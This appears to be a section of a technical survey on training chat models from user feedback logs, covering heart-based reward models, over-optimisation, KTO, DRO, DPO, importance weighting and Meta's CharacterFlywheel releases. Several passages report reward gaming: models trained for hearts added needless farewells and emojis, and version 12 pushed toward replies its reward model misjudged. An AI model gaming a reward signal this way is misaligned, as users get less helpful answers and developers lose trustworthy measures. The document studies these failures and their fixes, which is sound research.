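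The farewells probably explain little of the 28% increase. Even if adding "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, putting it in an extra 2.1% of replies would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone. That makes the result harder to judge, because most people would call a needless goodbye a fault, but some users may prefer a cheerful assistant, even one that annotators rate as slightly less helpful. The number of hearts doesn't show whether those users were better off.

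### A launch test and a training target

The heart model predicted hearts well but caused problems when used as a reward. Han and colleagues had tested its predictions on ten older models trained for other goals. Those models differed in many ways, and the ones with higher scores also got more hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. Once the score became the target, training favoured anything that raised it, including farewells at the wrong moment. Such replies were rare in the ten older models, so the correlation gave little information about them.

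Researchers usually call this problem over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a method Gao and colleagues devised to study it. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges and labels pairs of replies, and a smaller reward model learns from the labels. The researchers then train a language model against the smaller model and track its score from the gold model. Larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it.

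Meta's case was a little different, since real hearts rose along with predicted ones. The average predicted score rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions trained for hearts, both within the intervals for the live results. The reward model still predicted hearts fairly well, but the connection between a heart and a helpful answer weakened. A more accurate heart model would not have fixed that, and training with one might have led even faster to well-timed goodbyes that earn hearts.

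Tests on other reward models show a similar gap between how well a reward model judges replies and how well it works for training a language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how often each of 113 reward models picked the one correct reply out of four. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 replies to other questions, without training any model. Accuracy on the four-reply test correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies.

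The researchers also trained language models against 17 of the reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Benchmark accuracy predicted the results poorly. Reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 produced similar results, and some of the highest-scoring ones did badly. Those that did badly came from a different model lineage than the language model being trained, or had been trained on different prompts. This matters for a company that moves to a new base model and wants to keep its old reward model. Han and colleagues likewise found it important to use prompts similar to those each reward model was trained on.

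Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy alone does not show how well a reward model will work in training, and Malik and colleagues cite its finding that the variance of the scores matters too. A reward model that correctly ranks four replies but scores them all between 0.500 and 0.503 gives reinforcement learning a very weak signal, though it can still pick the best of the four.

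*The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a related distinction for coding agents. An evaluator that selects training examples mainly needs to avoid accepting bad ones, and losing some good ones is acceptable. In reinforcement learning, each score directly changes the model, so wrongly rejecting a good answer also teaches it something false.

### CharacterFlywheel's limited use of user signals

Meta's developers were more cautious with the chat models behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They still aimed for engagement, but based the main reward on comparisons by paid annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* explains that data on user behaviour stays noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas developers can control the quality and mix of annotators' comparisons.

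Each cycle begins with conversations from the current model. The developers filter them for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates, and adjust the mix so that at least 10% are opening turns and no character accounts for more than 3%. Annotators then read existing conversations or chat with the characters themselves. They choose the more engaging of two replies, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers. The developers discard pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model doesn't simply learn to judge replies by those differences.

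They then train two 70-billion-parameter preference models. One scores each reply separately, and the other compares two replies and picks the better one. Only the first guides reinforcement learning, but both help evaluate the result. A reply that exploits a flaw in one model may not work on the other, although both learn from the same annotators' ratings and could share mistakes.

Using annotators lets developers control who judges what, but annotators still disagree about which reply is more engaging. In one experiment, three people compared each pair of replies. A trained preference model matched a randomly chosen annotator's choice about 60% of the time, barely better than an untrained one. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained model was about 71% accurate, compared with 67% for the untrained model.

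User signals enter at the rejection-sampling stage. For each recent user message, the developers choose a suitable model from a pool that includes larger, 405-billion-parameter models Meta did not deploy in the product. That model generates several replies, and the reward model scores them. The developers add the best reply to the training set if its score is above a threshold. The two user-signal models they kept, for continued conversation and thumbs-up, also score the replies for this ranking. In a small study, these two models largely gave higher scores to the same versions as the preference model did.

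The developers first train the new chat model to imitate the selected replies, together with safety data, examples of image generation and search, and general training data from Llama 3.1. They then run a small round of Direct Preference Optimization, mostly to make urgent fixes to safety and style. Next, they run reinforcement learning against the preference model. They leave the user-signal models out of this step because of the four biases described earlier and a failed release, version 12. Candidates that pass offline checks go into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

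Rejection sampling optimizes less strongly for the user signals because it can only choose among replies that a model has already written. If one reply in 100 contains a needless farewell, picking the best of four can raise that share to at most four in 100. Repeating the process weakens this limit. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four, but they kept updating the model, so each step started from the habits that earlier steps had strengthened. CharacterFlywheel instead uses the user signals to help build one dataset per release, and its ranking relies mostly on annotators' preferences.

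Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. These results show that the pipeline as a whole served its purpose, but not how much the two user signals contributed, because each release changed many things at once. Even without those signals, user behaviour would have decided which versions counted as improvements, because the A/B tests measured engagement.

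### Weights and constraints

Han and colleagues combined their objectives with fixed weights, but they suggest that a constraint might work better. In the simplest version of weighting, the reward is a weighted sum of a reply's helpfulness score and its heart score, so a large enough heart score can make up for any loss of helpfulness. With a constraint, the heart score counts only if the reply reaches a minimum level of helpfulness.

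Suppose helpfulness and hearts are each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally. A plain, correct answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, for a total of 1.0. A charming goodbye scores 0.4 and 0.9, for a higher total of 1.3. If the developer requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.7, the goodbye gets no reward, and a correct answer with a friendly last line, at 0.75 and 0.5, ranks highest with 1.25. Han and colleagues expect a rule like this to allow a farewell when the user is leaving and block it otherwise.

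Weights are also hard to interpret. If the helpfulness scores of several replies differ by a whole point and their predicted heart rates differ by 0.01, helpfulness will decide almost every comparison, even with a fairly large weight on hearts. *GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each reward separately within a group of replies before adding the rewards up. This puts them on a common scale, but a high score on one can still compensate for a low score on another.

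Xu and colleagues apply constraints to each reply. Their method first converts the reward into the estimated probability that the reply beats a reference answer to the same prompt, which makes scores comparable across prompts. The reply keeps this reward if it passes every relevant check, and gets zero otherwise:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes all checks}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

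Here $\bar y$ is the reference answer. Some of the checks are simple programs that run code or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. Others are language models that look for unsafe content, needless refusals or false claims. The checks differ by task because a balance of helpfulness and harmlessness that suits a request for a recipe may be dangerous for a question about explosives.

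Other methods limit only the average harm score. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes this as the training objective given earlier plus the condition $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau$, where $c$ is the harm score and $\tau$ is the limit. *Safe RLHF* solves its version of this problem by subtracting a penalty for harm from the helpfulness reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that, during training, such methods give a constraint more weight while the model violates it and less once the model satisfies it. In practice, these methods therefore optimise a weighted sum whose weights change automatically, so the developer chooses an acceptable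 level of harm instead of guessing the weight that will produce it.

Replies can meet an average requirement even if some of them are bad. If a developer requires an average helpfulness of 0.7, nine replies at 0.8 and one useless goodbye at 0 average 0.72 and pass. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the adjustable-weight approach for guaranteeing safety only on average over training. It replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit. Expected harm is still an average over replies, so this method would not catch a rare failure either.

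The evidence for constraints is encouraging but indirect. Xu and colleagues report that their method beat PPO by 7.4% on a test of general chat and 12.5% on a set of harder questions. PPO's coding results fell sharply late in training, while theirs kept improving. But the PPO model learned from one merged reward model for all tasks, while the constrained models had a separate reward model for each type of task, so the gains can't all be attributed to the constraints. For engagement, the researchers measured success with the same classifier that had labelled the training pairs, so their results can't show whether real people liked the replies more.

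Han and colleagues left the helpfulness constraint for future work. Its success would depend on whether the helpfulness model gives a low score to an unnecessary goodbye, and on where the developer sets the minimum score. Above that minimum, extra helpfulness earns no further credit, so an excellent answer that scores 0.95 for helpfulness can lose to a warmer one that scores 0.71.

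## Training directly on logged replies

Developers can avoid relying on a reward model's predictions by training the new model on old replies that people rated. The drawback is that a different and perhaps weaker model wrote those replies.

### Imitating liked replies

The simplest method is to keep the replies with a thumbs-up and fine-tune the new model to imitate them. The input is a set of prompts $x$ with liked replies $y$, and the loss is

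$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss is small when the model gives the liked reply a high probability, so training produces a model that writes like the old model's liked replies.

Imitating well-liked old replies fails when the new model can already write better ones. If the best-liked old answer about rice ran to three paragraphs and the new model can answer well in one line, imitation makes it worse. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tested an extreme case by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on all the chatbot replies in WildFeedback, including ones that users had complained about and some from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison with a fixed set of replies, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.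 Keeping only liked replies would have removed many bad examples, but not the good replies that were still worse than what Qwen3-4B could write itself.

The ratings may also add little. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, studied Spanish translations of product titles on eBay, which shoppers could rate from one to five stars. Training on the five-star translations raised the new system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 28.4 to 34.4. Training on an equally large random selection of logged translations raised it to 34.2. Choosing translations by their stars therefore made no significant difference. The system had never been trained on product titles, so it gained from seeing any of them.

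Mistakes in choosing training examples can do lasting damage. In Kongsilp's simulations of an online shopping assistant, two-week runs tended to end worse when a larger share of the training examples were failures. The correlation was −0.81 across 97 runs.

### Labels for single replies

Imitation makes no use of thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that uses both. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired it. Each example is a prompt, one reply and a label, good or bad. The method first measures how much more likely the reply has become than under the reference model:

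$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0))] & \text{if the reply is good}\\ \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y)))] & \text{if the reply is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. The loss falls when good replies rise above this point and bad ones drop below it. Changing all replies indiscriminately also raises $z_0$, so it does not lower the loss. The number $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off.

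The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for uneven numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. In a log with 15 complaints for every positive reaction, each good example should therefore count 15 to 22.5 times as much as a bad one.

KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs pairs of replies, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. But most of the data in these experiments came from annotators' comparisons, which the researchers had split into single replies. Every reply had a label, whereas most replies in a product log have none.

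Because of this levelling off, an example has almost no further influence once the model strongly disagrees with its label. This protects the model from mistaken clicks, but it can also keep the model from learning a correct but unusual lesson. KTO also uses one reference point for a whole batch of examples, so it doesn't adjust for prompts on which users are easy to please. For example, it gives a thumbs-up on a goodbye as much weight as one on an explanation of a tax form.

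Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, address this with a method called Direct Reward Optimisation, or DRO. Each example is a prompt, one reply and a numerical score $r$. Alongside the policy, DRO trains a second network, $V(x)$, to estimate what score to expect on that prompt. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\Big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

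where $\tau$ does the same job as $\beta$ in the KL penalty. The formula rearranges the exact solution of the training objective, in which the best policy raises a reply's probability according to how far its score exceeds a baseline for the prompt. Suppose a thumbs-up scores 1, the expected score is 0.9 for goodbyes and 0.4 for tax questions, and $\tau=1$. A liked goodbye should then become about 1.1 times as likely as under the reference model, and a liked tax answer about 1.8 times.

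When a model trains on its own replies, subtracting a baseline like $V$ only reduces noise. The baseline's effect averages out because raising the probability of some replies lowers the probability of others. Richemond and colleagues point out that the effect doesn't average out when the replies come from another model. Without $V$, training would then raise the probability of even a two-star reply, because its rating is above zero.

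DRO's replies beat KTO's in 63.4% of automatic comparisons for a model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% for one with 3 billion. The comparison somewhat favoured DRO because it received the full scores, while KTO received only a label for whether each score was above the batch average. With only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, both methods would have the same information. The models were also very small compared with those in current products, and $V$ would be harder to learn from a real log, where most prompts occur once.

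### Pairs from logs and corrections

With two replies to the same prompt, the baseline cancels out and developers don't need to estimate it. This is how DPO works. Its loss is the one for training a preference model, with each reply's change in log-probability in place of its score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)$$

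The preferred reply is $y^+$ and the other is $y^-$. Training widens the gap between them and directly produces the new chat model.

DPO can favour the minority's choice when users disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer about rice and 40% a long one, and the reference model writes the long one nine times in ten. The policy that minimises DPO's loss gives the short answer only 14% of the time with $\beta=1$, but 86% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO, with equal weights, makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the other. They also warn that favouring majorities by design may be unfair to everyone else.

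Logs seldom contain two replies to the same message, so some researchers generate the second one. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, and it labeled 26.5% of them as new attempts containing feedback, such as a request for more detail. A small Llama model then used each of these messages to revise the earlier reply. The researchers trained the same Llama model with DPO to prefer the revision to the original, and also gave it a summary of what each user seemed to like.

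An automatic judge compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones on conversations held out from training. The model won 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after. A control model, trained on new answers written without the complaint or the old reply, won 46.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on new answers, and using the complaint and the old reply to write them added only 5.7 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0 this added half a point, which fits the mixed results Liu and colleagues got from similar rewrites.

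Jin and colleagues still used a reward model to discard poor pairs. Without this filtering, the gain on the WildChat test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. To avoid training on GPT's output, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new assistant replies, so the rejected replies in the pairs were not the ones users had complained about. A complaint about missing detail might therefore follow a reply that was detailed enough.

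*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) adds a step between the complaint and the revision. A language model first turns the user's later messages into positive instructions, such as "give the storage time first", leaving out small talk and new questions. It then revises the old answer to follow these instructions, which make it easier to check what the revision is supposed to fix.

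### Learning from the next message

A chatbot can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this ability to train on the logged reply without writing a new one. Each example is a conversation $x$, a reply $y$ and the user's next message $o$. The model calculates the probability of every token in the reply twice, once from the conversation alone and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. If the first probability of token $i$ is $p_i$ and the second is $q_i$, the token's value is

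$$A_i=\log q_i-\log p_i$$

Suppose the user answers four paragraphs about rice with "I only wanted the number of days". With that message in the prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the reply's words about bacteria and a higher one to the number of days. A token that drops from 30% to 3% gets a value of −2.3, and training makes it less likely in future.

The corresponding loss compares the two sets of probabilities at each token:

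$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$, and the bar means that the second set stays fixed during each update. Researchers call this self-distillation because a copy of the model with extra information serves as the teacher for the same model without it. An unrelated next message, such as an arithmetic problem, hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

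Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 such examples from WildFeedback, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies. Qwen3-4B, which had done badly when it imitated these replies, rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on every test, but its gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 was smaller, from 49.3% to 51.9%. When trained on conversations that had not been selected for feedback, it gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly. These results are good evidence that old replies can be useful even when they are bad examples to copy.

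The next message can also contain information that the model could not have had, such as that a user who asked for a pasta recipe is vegan. The student can then only learn to make pasta recipes vegan for everyone. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) reduces this problem by giving the student and the teacher the same running summary of the user's preferences, so that the student also has information that supports the teacher's answer.

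Agents, which work through a task in many steps, have a related problem. According to *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), a teacher that receives a complete successful attempt rewards copying that attempt, even where another action would suit the current step better. This can make the agent worse than it was before training. The paper proposes condensing what happened later into a short hint for each step.

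Luo and colleagues train the model to produce a reply given both the prompt and the written comment that the reply received. After training, they put a positive comment in the prompt and ask for a reply that would receive it. This method can also use bad replies, because the model learns which kinds of text receive which kinds of complaint.

None of these methods separates a reasonable request from a manipulative one. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through their follow-up messages.

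### Correcting for the change of model

A log over-represents the replies the old model gave most often. Suppose it gave reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20%, and users approve of A 50% of the time and of B 70%. The average approval in the log is $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.7=54\%$. If a new model gives B 80% of the time, its average approval should be 66%, but the plain average of the log would still be 54%.

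Importance weighting corrects for this. The new model's expected reward is a sum over all possible replies, and multiplying and dividing each term by the old model's probability leaves it unchanged:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)$$

The right-hand side averages over the old model's replies, which are what the log contains, and multiplies each rating by the importance weight $w=\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$. In the example, A has a weight of $0.2/0.8=0.25$ and B has a weight of $0.8/0.2=4$. A log of 1,000 replies would contain about 400 approvals of A and 140 of B. After weighting, these come to $100+560=660$, an approval rate of 66%.

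The correction makes the estimate right on average, but less precise. Most of the weighted total comes from 200 replies that count four times each. In this example, 1,000 old ratings give about as precise an estimate as 123 ratings of the new model's own replies.

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) turned this idea into a way of training systems such as search engines and ad selectors from their logs. The log has to include the probability with which the old system chose each output. The method picks the policy with the best weighted result after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, which grows with the variance of the weighted ratings. The penalty helps it avoid policies that look good only because of a few heavily weighted examples.

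They also identified two ways the approach can fail. If a developer records a thumbs-down as −1 and everything else as 0, a new model can reach the best possible estimate, 0, by never giving any reply in the log, whatever it says instead. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by rescaling the feedback so that logged replies can only add to the estimate. The second problem, which has no such fix, is that the log has no ratings for replies the old model never gave. If it never gave a one-line answer about rice, there is no rating to weight, and a larger log doesn't help.

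Commercial systems often have this second problem. eBay always showed the translation that its system ranked highest, so Kreutzer and colleagues had to use versions of these techniques designed for logs without random choice. Training on the star ratings gave a BLEU score of 28.2, slightly below the starting system's, and training on randomly shuffled ratings gave the same score. The ratings were a large part of the trouble, because they did not correlate with those of bilingual experts.

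Shoppers' behavior was more informative. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. If a shopper typed *candado* for a lock, for instance, the title would ideally use that word and not *cerradura*. The translated titles contained 68% of the search words, compared with 63% for the best system trained without this reward. The BLEU score hardly changed. The signal worked because it measured something specific that the shopper wanted, which few chatbot ratings do.

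### Long replies and clipped weights

The weight for a whole reply is the product of the weights of its tokens, so small differences compound quickly. If the new model makes each token 5% more likely, a reply of 200 tokens has a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If it makes each token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. In a log of 1,000 replies, one liked reply with a weight of 17,000 would by itself put the estimated approval at 1,700%.

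Such replies must be rare, because the weights average 1 over everything the old model would write. Most logs therefore contain none and give an estimate that is too low, while the occasional log that does contain one gives an estimate that is far too high. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance grows exponentially with reply length, which makes the plain method impractical for language models.

The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit $M$ with $M$. With a limit of 2 in the earlier example, B's weight falls from 4 to 2 and the estimate becomes $0.8\times0.25\times0.5+0.2\times2\times0.7=38\%$. This estimate varies much less from one log to the next, but it is 28 points too low, and lower than the approval of either reply. Dividing by the average weight, now 0.6, raises it to 63%. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, clipping can only lower the expected estimate,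 and it does so most for replies that the new model gives much more often than the old one did. It therefore biases training towards staying close to the old model.

Later work has mostly tried to find a better compromise. *EPIC* (2026) lists several earlier algorithms that accept some bias for stability, including PPO. It also lists ACER, which adds a term to correct for the clipping. PPO limits the weight of each token instead of the weight of the whole reply. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), the limits are usually 10% to 20% above and below 1, and setting both to 1 is the same as using no correction.

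*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) clips whole replies, but first replaces the product of the token weights with their geometric mean. In the example above, this turns 17,000 into 1.05. As *VESPO* points out, a reply of 20 tokens with the same 5% difference would also get 1.05, although its true weight is about 2.7. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) found that a fixed limit also discards different shares of short and long replies, which changes the objective the model is effectively trained on. It widens the limits, measured on a logarithmic scale, with the square root of the reply's length, and reports better results on mathematics problems.

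Another option is to leave the weights out. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) argues that a mild bias does less harm than extreme weights, which even a moderate change of model can produce. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave the weights out because their logs did not include the old models' probabilities. They tried training a stand-in for the old models to estimate those probabilities, but it made no meaningful difference.

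KTO, DRO and DPO have no importance weights in their losses either. They compare the new model with a reference model, not with the model that wrote the logged replies. But the importance ratio between the new model and the old one still appears in Richemond and colleagues' upper bound on DRO's error. If $V$ is wrong, the resulting policy can be less accurate where the two models' probabilities differ most. Developers can also apply importance weights when they train a reward model, which causes similar variance problems.

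Much of the recent work on clipping deals with small differences between models, such as between a model and a copy of itself from slightly earlier in the same training run. A chatbot log from last year is much harder to handle because the new model may come from different pre-training, and then nearly every long reply would have a weight close to zero or far above any sensible limit.

### Better models from weaker replies

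The strongest argument for keeping old data comes from work on pairs. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, suggest that a model can learn from the difference between two replies even if it could write a better one than either. They tested this first with something easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in a reply. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways:

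| Training | Average sections per reply |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate replies with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2, with DPO | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3, with DPO | 1.1 |
| Prefer one reply with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation reduced the number of sections in the model's replies towards three. Training on the pairs led the model to use more sections, far more than any reply in the data contained.

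The same thing happened with general quality. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer replies from a 3-billion-parameter model to replies from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, while the model that wrote the preferred replies scored 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, for which much larger models wrote the replies and GPT-4o judged them, gave 63.0. In a separate test, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate weaker models' preferred replies lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it to prefer those replies to the rejected ones raised the average to 64.5.

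Geng and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which two weak teachers both make mistakes, but one makes fewer. Subtracting the worse teacher from the better one leaves a direction that points, on average, towards the right answer. The remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own, so for a while training helps the student more than it harms it.

Preferred replies from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, much weaker than the student, still helped, but less. Widening the quality gap between the two replies helped only up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Pairs from much stronger models sometimes made the student worse, as when training taught it to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's replies to those of a 32-billion or 14-billion one, perhaps because it learned to avoid the rejected replies, which were better than its own.

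These results partly answer the question BlenderBot 3's developers raised in 2022, whether feedback on a weak model can help a much stronger one. It can if the data shows which of two replies is better and the difference is real. But the pairs in these experiments were unusually clean. Both replies answered the same prompt, and GPT-4o agreed 80.5% of the time with the labels, which favored the larger model's reply. Product logs mostly contain single replies, with ratings that also depend on users' moods and habits. A company could get similar pairs by running two of its old models on the same prompts, but this wouldn't use the users' feedback.

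Pairs that do come from users carry a particular risk, because training can push a model far beyond the examples. If users slightly prefer the warmer of two old replies, DPO may produce a model much warmer than either reply, just as training on a preference for three headings over two led to 81 headings.

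## Why feedback on one version misjudges the next

Old ratings can mislead a developer even if every user rated honestly and the log is enormous, because the new version will work under different conditions. Each record in a log holds a conversation $x$ ending with a user's message, the model's reply $y$ and a reaction $s$. How often a given record occurs depends on three probabilities:

$$p(x,y,s)=p(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)\,p(s\mid x,y)$$

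Here $p(x)$ is how often users bring conversation $x$ to the product, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is how often the model gives reply $y$ to it, and $p(s\mid x,y)$ is how likely people are to have reaction $s$ to that reply. A new release can change all three.

The replies change because the model does, as when a one-line answer about rice replaces four paragraphs.

Conversations change between versions partly because users adapt. People who get one-line answers may ask more follow-up questions, and the model's earlier replies become part of the conversation it has to continue. New features also change conversations. Starting with version 9, Meta's characters could generate images on request, so public logs from before then contain no reactions to those images.

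Feedback changes when the raters or the interface change. If a company moves its thumbs-up button out of a menu and puts it under every reply, more people will probably click it, even if they like the replies no better. Paid annotators' judgements can also shift. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta kept its annotation guidelines as constant as it could, but changed some questions when the product gained features or the model developed new faults.

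Developers can correct for a change in replies from the log alone, using the importance weights described earlier, if they know how probable each reply was under the old model. To correct for a change in conversations, they also need recent user messages, but not new ratings. They can then give extra weight to old records that resemble current conversations, or have the new model answer the recent messages and score its answers with a reward model. A change in reactions is harder to correct for because the log holds only old reactions. Developers have to measure it by collecting new ratings, ideally of some of the same replies.

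### Accuracy on later batches

Meta's developers measured how quickly their preference models went out of date. In late 2024 they trained four successive models, each on all the annotators' comparisons collected by then, and tested every model on four dated batches. For comparisons in which annotators read existing conversations, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the annotators' choice higher.

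| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each model was correct about 72–74% of the time on the newest batch in its training data, but only 55–62% of the time on later batches, where guessing would give 50%. When annotators had themselves chatted with the characters, accuracy fell from 61–67% on the newest batch to 50–55% on later ones.

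The September model lost 15 points on a batch dated only 25 days later, then hardly got worse on later ones. It had probably learned many patterns that held only in its own batches. For example, Meta used special rewriting prompts to produce some of the replies that annotators compared. If annotators usually preferred the rewritten replies in September, a model could have done well on that batch just by recognising their style. *CharacterFlywheel* does not separate effects like this from changes in the conversations or the annotators.

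The December model was as accurate on the September batch as the September model. If annotators had reversed their preferences during the autumn, a single model would have struggled to match both batches, so their standards probably stayed much the same. Meta's developers attribute this to their consistent guidelines.

All these models learned from annotators, not from users' clicks. Models trained on user signals could go out of date faster, since no guidelines keep users' habits constant, but Meta's table doesn't include any such models.

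### Conversations with older versions

Meta also ran an experiment that nearly isolates the change in conversations. In its reinforcement learning, the model writes only the final reply to a fixed stretch of conversation. The character's earlier lines come from whichever version was live at the time. The developers trained two copies of the same model, one on users' conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions.

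In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth, which measures how much active users used the characters, and 1.6% higher engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used them. Both copies had trained on replies they generated themselves, so stale replies can't explain the difference. Version 14, as a complete release, raised depth by a similar 11.2%, but it also raised breadth by 8.8%.

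Old conversations can also pass on an older version's habits, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns. In another experiment, Meta's developers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them directly. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The developers concluded that the model had picked up the habit from the conversation histories. The reward model might also have given higher scores to a chatty tone that tends to come with emojis. Meta now also cleans the conversations before training.

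### The failure of version 12

Version 12 of the character model did very well on one of Meta's measures and then disappointed users. Before each release, the developers calculate a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's. Successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on the measure based on user traffic, but only 43.7% on the one based on internal traffic, which comes from testers such as contractors and researchers. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the two measures in one place as win rates on two sets of conversations, and in another as win rates from reward models trained on each set.

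In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%. Version 11 had raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.47%. The developers concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. The gap between the two win rates was a warning sign, since a real improvement should have raised both.

Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. The developers responded by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer emojis. Because the guidelines changed, labels from before and after version 12 followed slightly different rules.

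Even the reward models' ordinary win rates had overstated improvement. Before the public launch, human judges preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward models' win rates were 53.6% to 57.6%. If people barely prefer one version to the next, a win rate of 70.7% is more likely to come from a reward model's mistakes than from a large improvement in quality.

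Meta's developers then decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, and engagement rose again. The evidence for the exact figure is thin, because it comes from eight public releases with one clear failure, and the developers changed other things at the same time. The limit stops a new version from moving too far from replies that people have judged, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate, and it could hold back a large, real improvement.

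### The limits of a larger log

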